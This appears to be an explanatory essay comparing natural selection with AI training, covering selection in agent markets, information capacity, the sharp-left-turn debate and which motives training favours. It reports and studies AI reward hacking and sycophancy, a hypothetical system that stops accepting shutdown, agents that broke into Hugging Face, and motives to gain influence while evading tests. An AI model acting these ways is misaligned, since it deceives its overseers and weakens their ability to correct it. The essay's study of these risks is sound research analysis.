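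However, what people approve of is not always good for them, and training AI systems to win approval can cause harm even if the systems want nothing for themselves. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which training models for human approval made them sycophantic, meaning that they told people what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy. It also cites an experiment by Batu El and James Zou, who tuned models to compete for an audience's approval and found that harmful behaviour increased.

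An experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues shows how a market can produce a bad trait that nobody is paying for. They set up populations of 20 AI agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with slightly different written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Agents began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using reworded instructions from one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents never learned the rules of the market or how well they were doing.

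One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer, and accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. The other charged one unit for every token an agent wrote and did not penalise errors. Agents started out writing about 309 tokens per problem, so a typical agent lost a net 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. Agents that wrote less survived longer, and by the end the average had fallen to 160 tokens. The surviving instructions included "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word". Accuracy fell to 10 per cent because the model needs to write out its working to get such sums right.

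In a third set of populations, Pilgrim and colleagues replaced two agents at random each round. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent, which could have been due to chance. Rewording the instructions may therefore by itself improve accuracy slightly, but it can't explain the collapse in the second market.

Both sides can cite this result. The same model evolved in opposite directions under different payment rules, as Boudry and Friederich would predict. But the second market produced nearly useless agents by selecting for cheapness, which most real customers also want. Real customers would stop paying for arithmetic that was wrong nine times out of ten, but they might keep paying for legal research or medical advice that had become slightly worse, because they often cannot check it.

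Boudry would not call any of this natural selection. When a company breeds AI systems to hold people's attention, the harm comes from the company's wish for profit, as it does when a tobacco company designs a more addictive cigarette. The distinction matters in practice because governments can regulate companies, unlike bacteria. It helps less when no one intended the outcome, as in the market that charged for tokens.

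### When selection favours helping people

Samuel Butler, a Victorian novelist, suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because they depended on people to exist. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, use a mathematical model to ask when this would be true. In their model, a lineage consists of many AI instances that share a design. Each instance either spends everything it earns on making more copies or gives up a fraction, c, of its earnings to provide a service to people. Lo and Zhao call the first choice self-directed and the second aligned.

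Even if AI systems depend on people, alignment spreads only if people give more support to the instances that helped them. If aligned instances make people healthier and richer, people can support more AI of every kind, including lineages that contributed nothing. The helpful lineage alone uses resources to help people, but its competitors share the benefit.

Suppose that people reward an aligned instance with probability s and mistakenly reward a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. A reward adds a fraction B to the number of copies an instance would normally leave, which is m. On average, an aligned instance leaves m(1 − c + sB) copies and a self-directed instance leaves m(1 + (1 − s)B). The first number is at least as large as the second when

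rB ≥ c, where r = 2s − 1.

Here r measures how well people direct their rewards. It is 1 if they never make a mistake and 0 if they reward both kinds equally often. When the inequality holds, selection favours lineages that always help. The inequality resembles Hamilton's rule, by which animals evolve to help relatives when the benefit, multiplied by how closely they are related, exceeds the helper's own loss.

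If helping costs 10 per cent of an instance's earnings and people are right 90 per cent of the time, r is 0.8 and the reward must be at least 12.5 per cent. The middle column of the table gives the minimum reward for other levels of accuracy.

| How often people are right (s) | Smallest reward that makes helping pay | Helpful share with no rewards |
|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 10% | 20% |
| **90%** | 12.5% | 8% |
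| **75%** | 20% | 0% |
| **60%** | 50% | 0% |
| **50%** | No reward is enough | 0% |

The last column shows a second way alignment can survive. Instances of one lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can stop all of them at once. If people then restore mainly the instances that helped them, a lineage that never helps may not recover, though it grows faster in normal times. The most successful lineages therefore help some of the time. The figures assume a 2 per cent chance of such a failure in each cycle of training and use, and again assume that helping reduces growth by 10 per cent. Even if people always judge correctly which instances helped them, selection favours helping only 20 per cent of the time, which is the probability of failure divided by the reduction in growth. If they are right less than about 86 per cent of the time, selection favours no help at all.

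This insurance loses its value as AI systems become able to restore themselves. With the same figures, selection stops favouring any alignment once a lineage's own capacity for recovery reaches about 20 per cent of what people provide, however accurately people judge. People may also become worse at judging which systems are helpful. Finding out takes individual effort but benefits everyone, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others. Lo and Zhao find that harsher penalties do not necessarily solve the problem, because very strong penalties can favour systems that evade inspection over systems that comply.

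The numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes that helping people puts an AI lineage at some disadvantage. For most AI products today, helping customers brings in the money that funds more copies, so B is large and the inequality holds easily. Boudry and Friederich call this situation domestication. Under the inequality, it could end even if people keep control of reproduction. If a sycophantic model earns the rewards of a helpful one, s falls, and as s approaches one half, even very large rewards stop favouring real help.

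### Learning what people reward

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, apply a similar model to conflicts between finishing a task and following a rule. For example, an assistant may have to choose between sending a document that someone has urgently requested and withholding it because it is confidential. Suppose that in 80 per cent of generations people reward only the copies that finish the task, and in the other 20 per cent they reward only those that follow the rule. People judge every copy in a generation by the same standard, and copies that made the wrong choice leave no successors.

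A single copy does best by always finishing the task, but a lineage in which every copy does this dies out the first time people reward following the rule instead. Suppose that each rewarded copy leaves two successors and the others leave none, and that people reward finishing the task in eight of ten generations and following the rule in the other two. If 80 per cent of a lineage's copies finish the task and the rest follow the rule, the lineage grows by a factor of 1.6 in each of the eight generations and shrinks to 0.4 of its size in each of the other two, so it ends up 6.9 times as large. If 95 per cent finish the task, it ends up only 1.7 times as large. Brennan and colleagues prove that a lineage grows fastest in the long run when the share of its copies making each choice matches how often people reward that choice.

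Brennan and colleagues then compare three kinds of agent. One always does the task. Another gives the task and the rule fixed weights. If the task has any weight, a sufficiently valuable task will almost always outweigh the rule, even where people never accept a violation. The third keeps count of what people have rewarded in each situation and adjusts its behaviour to match. They call this socialisation. In a simulation with 144 situations, the agent that only did tasks lasted 1.6 generations on average. The agent that learned from experience eventually fell short of ideal growth by only about a fifteenth as much as the best agent with fixed weights.

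Socialisation can also go wrong, because the agent learns whatever its surroundings reward. In a test environment that scores only finished tasks, selection favours agents that ignore the rules, and later training in such an environment can undo what an agent learned from people. Brennan and colleagues suggest that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face may be an example, since they had a single measure of success, though it is unclear from the incident how they acquired their behaviour.

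The result about matching depends on all the copies facing the same verdict. If each copy is judged by its own customer, and 80 per cent of customers reward finishing the task while the rest want the rule followed, the lineage grows fastest by always finishing the task. Customers who individually drop agents for breaking a rule may therefore have little effect on which lineages spread. A developer or regulator who withdraws every copy of a model after a serious violation puts much stronger pressure on the lineage to follow the rule.

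## Speed: how fast each process learns, and whether a sudden jump follows

The only information natural selection uses about each individual is how many offspring it leaves. Gradient descent computes a separate correction for every parameter at every update, so it can store far more information much sooner. Two arguments about AI's goals start from this difference. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that selection made people honest partly because the genome had no room for anything more elaborate, and that a neural network has plenty of room. Soares also expects AI's abilities to rise suddenly, like the rise that set humans apart from other animals, and the methods that kept its goals in line to fail at the same time.

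### How much selection can learn in a generation

Suppose each pair of parents has 16 children, of whom two survive to breed. If a share p of the children carry a gene variant, its share among the survivors can be at most 8p, even if every child that carries it survives. In general, if one in k offspring survives, a variant's share can grow at most k-fold in a generation. A variant carried by one in 1,024 individuals must double its share ten times to take over the population, which amounts to ten bits of information. One generation can supply at most log₂ k bits, or three in this example, so the variant needs at least four generations.

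Yudkowsky uses the same example of a family of 16 in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), and estimates the figure for mammals at roughly one bit per generation. A pair would need only four young to reach that rate if selection alone decided which two survived. Many mammals have more, but luck decides some of the deaths.

This limit applies to the whole genome only if offspring inherit the genome as a block from one parent. Sexual reproduction shuffles variants into new combinations, so many of them can spread at once. Suppose 100 genes each have a good and a bad version, distributed at random. The average individual has 50 good versions, and most have between 45 and 55. If only the better half of the population breeds, the breeders average about 54. Their children do too, because shuffling does not change how common each version is. The average has risen by about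 four good versions in one round of selection, which the simple limit would count as one bit. With 10,000 genes, it would rise by about 40.

MacKay (2002), in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, shows that the gain grows with the square root of G, the number of sites in the genome that matter. Once the population settles into a steady pattern, it gains about

0.62 √(f(1 − f)G)

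bits per generation, where f is the share of sites that already have the good version. With 100 million sites, half of them good, this comes to about 3,100 bits.

MacKay's model overstates how fast selection works. In the model, a population that starts with random versions at 100 million sites has the right version at every site within about 25,000 generations, which is hard to believe of any real species. The model assumes that each good version helps by the same amount regardless of the others, but real genes often work only in combination. When MacKay simulated sites that mattered in pairs, the sexual population at first did worse than an asexual one because shuffling broke up good pairs. It eventually overtook the asexual population because it cleared out harmful mutations better.

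A similar complication undid Yudkowsky's attempt to calculate how much useful information a genome can hold. Copying errors damage about one DNA letter in 100 million per generation. Yudkowsky assumed that removing each harmful mutation requires one death, which would mean selection could protect only about 100 million letters, or 25 megabytes. He withdrew the figure after a simulation failed to confirm it. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* explains that if individuals carry N harmful mutations on average, the worse half of the population carries about √N more than the better half, so one death can remove many mutations at once.

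Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a more general limit. They measure information by how much selection changes the probability of each outcome, compared with what chance alone would produce. The limit depends on how unequally individuals reproduce:

C = Σ x<sub>g</sub> w<sub>g</sub> log₂ w<sub>g</sub>.

Here x<sub>g</sub> is the share of the population with genotype g, and w<sub>g</sub> is how many offspring those individuals leave relative to the average. If one in k survives, w is k for the survivors and 0 for the rest, so C is log₂ k, as before. But an asexual population of N individuals can gain at most N × C bits in a generation, and the limit doubles if selection acts on both parents. A sexual population of 10,000 that loses half its members each generation can therefore gain at most 20,000 bits per generation.

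Populations approach this limit only when selection on each site is weak. If selection allows only the carriers of one new variant to breed, that variant takes over immediately and the population gains C bits rather than N × C. Hledík and colleagues think earlier limits were stricter because they came from models that left out chance. In one of their simulations, weak selection on 1,000 sites maintained 88 bits of information in a population of 40, with C at about 0.0012 bits per generation.

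Reasonable estimates for a species like ours therefore run from about one bit per generation to a few thousand. Roughly 250,000 generations have passed since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. At one bit per generation, selection could have added 31 kilobytes in that time, and at MacKay's rate about 97 megabytes.

### How much a language model can hold

The human genome can store 750 megabytes, though much of it is repetitive and probably does little. Researchers measure the storage capacity of language models by training them on data without patterns, which a model can learn only by memorising. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) did this with random data and small language models of several sizes. Each model's memorisation levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

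Other methods give different figures for how much a model can store. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) used invented facts and found that models stored about 2 bits per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which by the paper's estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained small models to memorise random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the undisclosed sizes of models from the facts they can recall, uses a range of 2 to 4.

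The table applies three of these figures to K2-Horizon's largest model, which has 379 billion parameters. This assumes that results from much smaller models still hold at that size.

| Source of the estimate | Bits per parameter | Capacity of a model with 379 billion parameters | Compared with the human genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*** | 0.8 | 38 gigabytes | 50 times |
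| ***Physics of Language Models*** | 2 | 95 gigabytes | 130 times |
| **Morris and colleagues** | 3.6 | 171 gigabytes | 230 times |

K2-Horizon's pretraining took 450,000 updates. If it filled the network's capacity at 2 bits per parameter, each update stored 1.7 million bits on average. Even if it filled only a hundredth of that capacity, each update stored an average of 17,000 bits, more than five times what MacKay's formula allows in a human generation.

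The gap is smaller in reinforcement learning. In pretraining, each update uses the network's prediction error on all 34 million tokens. A pass-or-fail score in reinforcement learning provides at most one bit per attempt, even if the attempt lasts hours. In this respect, reinforcement learning resembles natural selection, although gradient descent still uses the score to adjust each parameter separately.

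### Random changes and gradients

Mutations are random with respect to what an organism needs, whereas a gradient shows which way to change every parameter. The gradient's advantage grows with the number of parameters. With two parameters, a random step will often point roughly the right way. With n parameters, a small random step typically changes the error about 1/√n as much as an equally long step along the gradient, and it is as likely to increase the error as to reduce it. For a billion parameters, 1/√n is about 1/32,000, and finding a direction half as good as the gradient would require combining the results of about 330 million random steps.

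Yet random changes can, on average, follow the same path as gradient descent. Whitelam, Selin, Park and Tamblyn proved this in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2021) for a procedure that makes a small random change to a network's parameters, then accepts or rejects it according to its effect on the error. The result holds for the average over many separate runs, provided the changes are small enough. It doesn't cover how many attempts are needed, so gradient descent could still be enormously faster.

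Surprisingly, random changes can sometimes compete on speed as well. An evolution strategy makes many slightly altered copies of a network, scores them, and moves the original towards the copies that did best. Qiu and colleagues, in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), used this method to fine-tune language models with billions of parameters. They needed only about 30 copies per round and often got better results than standard reinforcement learning.

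The likely explanation is that very few directions matter once a model is capable. If performance on a task depended on only 1,000 independent directions, random changes in the others would do little harm. Thirty trials would then give a direction about 17 per cent as good as the gradient, instead of 0.02 per cent. But these models had learned language through gradient descent, so Qiu and colleagues' result does not show that random changes could have replaced pretraining.

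An evolution strategy also changes the finished network directly, whereas a mutation changes a genome, from which a brain must then develop. This result therefore doesn't affect arguments that depend on the genome being small, but it does weaken arguments that depend on selection having no access to gradients.

### Whether a small genome favoured honesty

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares base an argument about honesty on the limited size of the genome. They point out that our ancestors did better if other people trusted them, and that genes that made people care about their friends were a simple way to earn that trust. Pretending to care would have required more detailed instructions about when a lie was safe than the genome could hold. The order of events also mattered, because our ancestors had to seem honest in many situations before they were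 clever enough to judge when they could get away with lying.

A large neural network can store far more separate rules than a genome can. A million rules of 1,000 bits each would fill a sixth of the human genome but only about 0.1 per cent of K2-Horizon's capacity, at 2 bits per parameter. Training could therefore produce a model that behaves honestly in each situation it met in training, without any general concern for honesty. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the language models of 2024 were largely enormous collections of fairly shallow patterns like these, although by August 2025 they thought newer models were less shallow.

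The genome's size explains less than they suggest. Genes need not contain a guide to lying, because they can build a brain that learns one. They could also make people afraid of being caught rather than attached to honesty, probably without taking up more room, and plenty of people do lie when they expect to get away with it. The order of events is a better explanation, and it is reversed for language models, which read countless lies, along with accounts of why they worked or failed, before developers start training them to be honest.

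Even a model with a large capacity may have to find general patterns instead of storing everything separately. K2-Horizon's largest model saw 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining. Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, it had room for less than a tenth of a bit per token, so it had to generalise. In experiments by Morris and colleagues, models memorised until they were full, then memorised less as they began to generalise. The later training that is supposed to make a model honest uses far less data, so the pressure to generalise is much weaker. A large model could store a separate response to every example.

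Pope argues that direct access to parameters gives developers an advantage, because an optimiser that can calculate the effect of each parameter controls a system better than one that can only keep or discard whole systems. This holds even if the person using the optimiser doesn't know how the system works inside. For example, developers can adjust the parameters that produce a particular dishonest answer, while natural selection could make people honest only by changing genes that influenced how their brains grew and learned.

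Developers also start with human writing. Estep compares this to innate knowledge, since the language a model learns from contains human values and motives, much as an animal's genome contains its instincts. Language also carries what people learned during their lives, which genes cannot. Estep concludes that developers may need to select and refine the human values already there more than instil them. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a model can predict human values without sharing them.

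Pope is right that developers have finer control than natural selection had, but that control extends only to what they measure. If their tests can distinguish honest answers from clever lies, gradient descent will favour honesty more precisely than selection ever could. But it will favour a certain kind of lie just as precisely if the tests fail to detect it, and a large network has the capacity to learn exactly which lies go undetected.

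### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts that some AI system will start to work well far outside the situations it was trained on. It could master physics, bioengineering and psychology without being trained specifically for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. At the same time, the system's good behaviour would turn out to be shallow. Soares calls this a "sharp left turn".

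Soares imagines a company that trains AI systems in video games. To make sure people can shut the systems down, it teaches them to let certain characters remove them from a game. It also teaches them not to strip-mine in Minecraft, so that they will not do needless damage. The systems answer moral questions well too. Then one of them becomes far more capable. It still avoids wishful thinking, as it was trained to, because accurate beliefs help with everything, but it no longer accepts shutdown, because that would now interfere with its goals.

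Soares expects this difference because an agent can learn the same lessons about how to think from many tasks. Someone who learns arithmetic by counting apples can use it to count money, and any mistakes will tend to show up in the results. Nothing comparable corrects goals that developers didn't intend, because an agent can think accurately in pursuit of almost any goal. Soares's main example is again human evolution, in which people did not start to pursue genetic fitness once they could understand it.

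The prediction combines two claims, that an AI's abilities will rise suddenly and that control of its goals will fail when they do. To support the first claim, Soares again cites humans, who very quickly by evolutionary standards used machines to travel faster, fly higher and carry more than any other animal. Humans pulled ahead without being able to redesign their own brains, so Soares is not mainly thinking of an AI that rewrites itself.

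This prediction is difficult to test in advance. Soares expects AI systems to do better and better on measures of good behaviour before the turn, and says this would create a false sense of security. Soares also admits that we have already seen most of the evidence that would give advance warning, and calls this inconvenient. The prediction could still be right, but the case for it therefore depends heavily on the comparison with humans.

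### Pope's calculation

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* offers an explanation of the sudden jump in human capabilities that would not apply to AI. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years. Each brain then makes about 1.2 billion updates while natural selection makes one. Pope says that in most animals, death erases everything the brain has learned, and only the small change in the population's genes remains. Humans developed culture, which let them pass on some of their learning. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning were passed on, culture would still advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

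On this account, human brains had been learning quickly all along, and culture kept what they learned from being lost, so humans did not suddenly acquire a much better way of thinking.

The ratio depends on how many bits selection adds per generation. One ten-thousandth of a person's updates is roughly 126,000 updates. If each were worth one bit, culture would be 126,000 times as fast as selection at one bit per generation, but only about 40 times as fast at MacKay's rate of 3,100 bits. Even a fortyfold acceleration would look sudden in the fossil record, so Pope's explanation still works at the lower ratio.

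AI developers have no comparable supply of discarded learning that they could start keeping, because they do not run billions of steps of learning and then delete the result after one step of an outer process. They put most of their computing power into training one large model. Researchers have tried giving the inner process more computation than the outer one, but nowhere near a billion times as much. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times as much, and later work performed about as well with almost no inner computation.

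Developers train each new model from scratch, which wastes the computation used on earlier ones. But each leading model uses much more computation than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11 per cent as much as the newest one, so even reusing all of that computation would not produce a large jump.

Something closer to Pope's reserve exists after training. A language model can learn a new fact during a conversation, but unless its developers have given it some form of memory, the fact is lost when the conversation ends, much as an animal's learning dies with it. If developers found a reliable way to combine what millions of copies learn at work, as in Drexler's fleet learning, abilities might rise quickly. The jump would probably be much smaller than the human one, because companies already spend heavily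 on training and can use records of past conversations as data.

### What happened with culture

Pope's argument requires that we know why humans pulled ahead, and Jan Kulveit's *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* argues that we don't. Many animals pass on some of what they learn. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers leave dams to the next generation. In parts of a monkey's cortex, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another do the same, which could make imitation a rich source of information. If passing on more learning was so valuable, and animals had the means to do it, it is odd that this took so long to evolve.

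Kulveit suggests that culture may have started a second evolutionary process, in which ideas rather than genes multiplied and competed. This process led to the use of fire, language and trade. If so, human children's extra capacity to learn from adults might be a result of culture rather than its cause. Kulveit compares treating it as the cause to looking at a chihuahua and concluding that its wild ancestors must have been unusually loyal.

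If humans pulled ahead because they could pass on more information, similar progress in AI should depend on how much information its developers can preserve, which they can measure. If humans instead happened on a particular idea that opened the way to many others, progress could be much more sudden. Kulveit illustrates this with an imaginary world in which repeating the right 128 bits casts a spell that makes the speaker far more successful. People in that world could have plenty of capacity to pass the spell on without having discovered it.

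The timing also counts against explaining the jump by brains alone. A commenter on Kulveit's article points out that our species appeared about 300,000 years ago but began farming only about 12,000 years ago, and did so independently in several places. Early humans had only a moderate advantage over their relatives. This is a problem for Soares, who attributes the jump to a kind of general intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees lack, because that intelligence by itself doesn't easily explain the long delay.

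In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Mowshowitz disputes Pope's conclusion that we can learn nothing from the human case. He argues that we would surely be less worried about AI if civilisation had taken millions of years of slow, steady progress and people had consciously pursued genetic fitness throughout. Because that did not happen, he concludes, we should be somewhat more worried.

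How strongly the human case suggests a sudden jump in AI depends on how confident we are in Pope's explanation. Suppose someone gives equal weight to two theories. The first is that capable minds tend to make sudden jumps, so a human jump was certain. The second is that the outcome depended on special features of human evolution. If the second theory also makes the jump certain, the jump favours neither theory, and each stays at 50 per cent. If the second theory gave the jump only an even chance, the first rises to 67 per cent. Kulveit's doubts about culture make it hard to claim that the jump was certain under the second theory, so the human case is still some evidence for the first. But it is one event with several plausible explanations, so it gives little guidance about how sudden a jump in AI would be.

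### AI that speeds up AI research

Pope accepts that AI could still improve very quickly, either by contributing to AI research or by seeking out new training data that gives it useful abilities. To get better at bioengineering, for example, an AI system might run and analyse its own experiments much faster than human scientists do.

AI systems have begun, in a limited way, to help produce training data and to contribute to AI research. K2-Horizon, for example, learned partly from machine-generated text and from the results of its own actions, but people decided what data to produce. AI's contribution to research is easier to see at Anthropic, where, by the company's figures, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of new code by May 2026. According to Estep, Anthropic says it is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that this is speeding up its work. It also says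 AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that this ability is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

When AI writes 80 per cent of the code, research speeds up by less than a factor of five, because researchers also choose questions, interpret results and wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. Suppose writing code once took 40 per cent of their time, and AI now does four-fifths of it instantly. Work that used to take 100 days would take 68, so research would go about 1.5 times as fast.

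Automation speeds up research more as less work is left for people. If AI did 80 per cent of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go five times as fast. At 95 per cent it would go 20 times as fast, and at 99 per cent 100 times. Steady progress in automation could therefore produce a late and rather sudden acceleration, unless a shortage of chips held it back. Pope likewise expects progress to speed up sharply around the time AI contributes more than people do.

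Pope still expects this to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, and easier to manage because researchers can experiment along the way. Mowshowitz doubts that the difference matters much. AI systems that improve AI training closely resemble people who work out how to teach others, which is how Pope thinks humans pulled ahead. And if AI systems could do the work of human researchers, faster and in many copies, they might go from assisting people to far surpassing them within a few years, which Mowshowitz calls "a sharp enough left turn".

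Soares also predicts that methods for controlling AI would stop working as ability rises rapidly. Pope thinks they would mostly keep working, because they have survived many changes that human researchers made to AI training. For instance, methods for training a model on human preferences still worked after developers changed how they balanced a model's size against the amount of data. A new architecture might disrupt some settings, but engineers could fix this in the ordinary way. Mowshowitz answers that these changes all involved systems of similar ability, whereas the worry is about much more capable systems.

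Developers still use reinforcement learning from human preferences on today's models, which are far more capable than those of 2023. This is some evidence for Pope's view, but it is weaker evidence about a future in which AI systems do most of the research, because people have so far had time to notice and fix problems. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, traces part of the disagreement to the different scenarios writers imagine. Those who expect control to hold tend to imagine AI under close supervision, while those who expect it to fail tend to imagine AI learning and acting with much more autonomy.

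AI-assisted research is therefore the more likely route to a sudden jump, and it would threaten control of AI's goals in a more straightforward way than Soares describes. Suppose a company releases a new model every six months and spends six weeks testing each one. If research became 20 times as fast, a new model would be ready about every nine days. The company would have to automate the tests as well, slow down, or let models whose goals nobody had properly checked help design the next ones.

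## Objectives: what trained systems turn out to pursue

Developers need some idea of which goals training tends to produce to judge whether a new model's goals are acceptable. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce proxies for its objective, because natural selection left people wanting sweet food and sex (even with contraception) rather than the spread of their genes. Researchers have found proxies in trained AI systems too, but in recent language models they have more often found the model raising its score in ways the developers never intended.

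### Written and unwritten objectives

Nobody wrote down fitness as an objective for natural selection, and the traits that raise fitness change with the environment, as they did for moths when soot darkened the trees. Developers choose a training objective, can read it, and can change it when they dislike the results, but they can also state it badly.

One way to do so, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, is to confuse what people want with what they believe will bring it about. Suppose a developer wants a tutoring program to raise pupils' marks, and believes that pupils learn by doing exercises. The program earns one point for each mark a pupil gains and a tenth of a point for each exercise the pupil completes. In an hour of hard exercises, a pupil completes 10 and gains 5 marks, which earns the program 6 points. In an hour of trivial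 exercises, the pupil completes 100 and gains no marks, but the program earns 10 points. The program therefore scores higher by setting exercises that teach the pupil nothing.

Better checking solves only part of this problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, AI graders scored answers to medical and scientific questions against written criteria. Models trained with weak graders made large gains in score that stronger graders did not confirm. The models had learned, for example, to meet part of a criterion and get credit for all of it. Stronger graders greatly reduced this, but they could not help where the criteria left out an important flaw.

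A badly stated objective and a proxy can both lead to behaviour that nobody wanted. We can often tell which is responsible by checking how the behaviour scores on the training objective. It scores well if the agent is exploiting a badly stated objective, and badly if the agent is pursuing a proxy that no longer matches the objective.

### Reward and what a system wants

A system might also come to want reward for its own sake. Alexander Turner argues that reinforcement learning does not normally produce this. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the network led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later works out that it could press the button itself, it has little tendency to do so, because training has not strengthened any decisions aimed at getting the button pressed.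 It also has a reason not to press it, since the reward would train it to press the button instead of tidying up.

Selecting for something does not guarantee an agent that wants it. Natural selection, for example, favoured genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that want it. Turner uses this example to answer the common reply that training should produce systems that want reward because it selects systems that get a lot of it. Turner also doubts that evolution can tell us much about AI training, but the two positions are consistent because a single counterexample is enough to disprove a general rule.

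The argument also depends on the training method. Turner is mainly thinking of methods that strengthen or weaken whatever the system just did. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on LessWrong, reports an objection from the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. For example, a program that predicts the reward from each possible move and picks the move with the highest prediction bases its decisions on reward.

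Turner has since withdrawn part of the original argument, which assumed that a system would know nothing about reward early in training, when its motives form. A language model has already read about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. Turner therefore considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still doubts that ordinary training will produce it unprompted. Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic nudged a model step by step towards altering its own reward function, and the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

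What a model learns from human writing could also help developers. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that pretraining gives AI systems concepts such as helpfulness and honesty very early. A system can understand these concepts without caring about them, but Carlsmith thinks that having them early makes its motives more likely to form around them. He counts this among many differences between AI training and natural selection. Our ancestors had no concept of a gene, but a language model starts reinforcement learning with concepts of both honesty and a high score, and training could make it desire either one.

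### Which motives survive training

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris treat an AI system as a collection of cognitive patterns, meaning processes inside the network that influence what it does. A pattern gains influence if it causes behaviour that leads training to strengthen it. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions predicted to bring about a certain outcome. To predict a system's motivations, we need to ask how well each candidate would do in training and how likely it was to arise in the first place.

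Suppose an AI agent is learning to write programs and earns one point for each of ten tests its program passes. It might want to do the task well, to get a high score, or to gain influence after its release, perhaps because it has a long-term aim it could pursue once people rely on it. As long as the tests are correct, any of these motives will lead it to write a correct program and earn ten points, so developers can't use the score to tell which motive it has. The table shows what happens in other situations.

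| | Wants to do the task | Wants a high score | Wants later influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All ten tests are correct** | Writes a correct program: 10 points | Writes a correct program: 10 points | Writes a correct program: 10 points |
| **One test demands a wrong answer** | Writes a correct program: 9 points | Gives the wrong answer: 10 points | Gives the wrong answer: 10 points |
| **Developers offer 20 points for sabotaging the program** | Refuses: 10 points | Sabotages it: 20 points | Refuses: 10 points |
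| **After release, with nobody scoring** | Does the task | Probably acts as if someone might be scoring | Does the task until it sees a better way to gain power |

The faulty test shows why a badly stated objective favours motives that developers did not intend. If one task in 20 contains such a test, an agent that wants to do the task averages 9.95 points, and an agent with either of the other motives averages 10. Suppose each motive's influence grows in proportion to its average score, as in the simple model of natural selection, and wanting to do the task starts with 99 per cent of the influence. Its share falls to 89 per cent after 500 rounds, 40 per cent after 1,000 and less than 1 per cent after 2,000. Real training does not follow this formula, but the example shows how a small flaw in the objective can matter more as training goes on.

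The starting point of training also matters. According to Mallen and Shlegeris, many current models probably finish training without trying some of the ways of cheating that would have been rewarded, so training never reinforces that cheating. These models stay closer to what they learned in pretraining than you would predict from the reward alone.

To catch systems that want a high score, developers can offer a reward for sabotage. But a system that wants later influence will turn the offer down, because it expects developers to retrain any system that accepts. This testing could therefore remove a fairly manageable motive and leave a more dangerous one in place. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes another approach. Researchers train a model on documents that change its beliefs about what the grader rewards, so that pleasing the grader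 and doing what developers intended require different behaviour.

An AI system could also end up with a bundle of narrow motives, such as passing tests in programming tasks and flattering the grader in conversations. Mallen and Shlegeris call this a kludge. It is the closest counterpart to the many separate desires that natural selection gave people. Mallen and Shlegeris think varied training makes a kludge less likely, because a narrow motive doesn't help in a new kind of task, while wanting a high score helps in every task. But if developers use only a few kinds of scoring, one narrow motive for each may be enough to score well.

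It is harder to say whether training will favour wanting a high score or wanting later influence. There are vastly more long-term aims that would make a system want influence than ways of wanting a high score. But a system that wants the score directly does not have to keep working out how the score serves some distant aim, and training may favour this shorter reasoning. We cannot tell from either consideration how often each motive will arise.

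In a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Mallen compares these motives to human desires, such as those for status, novelty or children, which are stronger in some people than in others. Selection favoured each of these desires in at least some of our ancestors, and today they lead to very different lives. Mallen adds that much of what people want comes from culture rather than selection among our ancestors, and expects something similar once AI systems can remember and communicate reliably over long periods. The model also leaves out the effect of a system reflecting on its own motives, which Mallen thinks might be the main influence on them.

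### Proxies in simple games

The best-known example of a proxy in a trained system comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play it with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before. In a similar experiment, an agent that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept going to that corner after the researchers moved the cheese.

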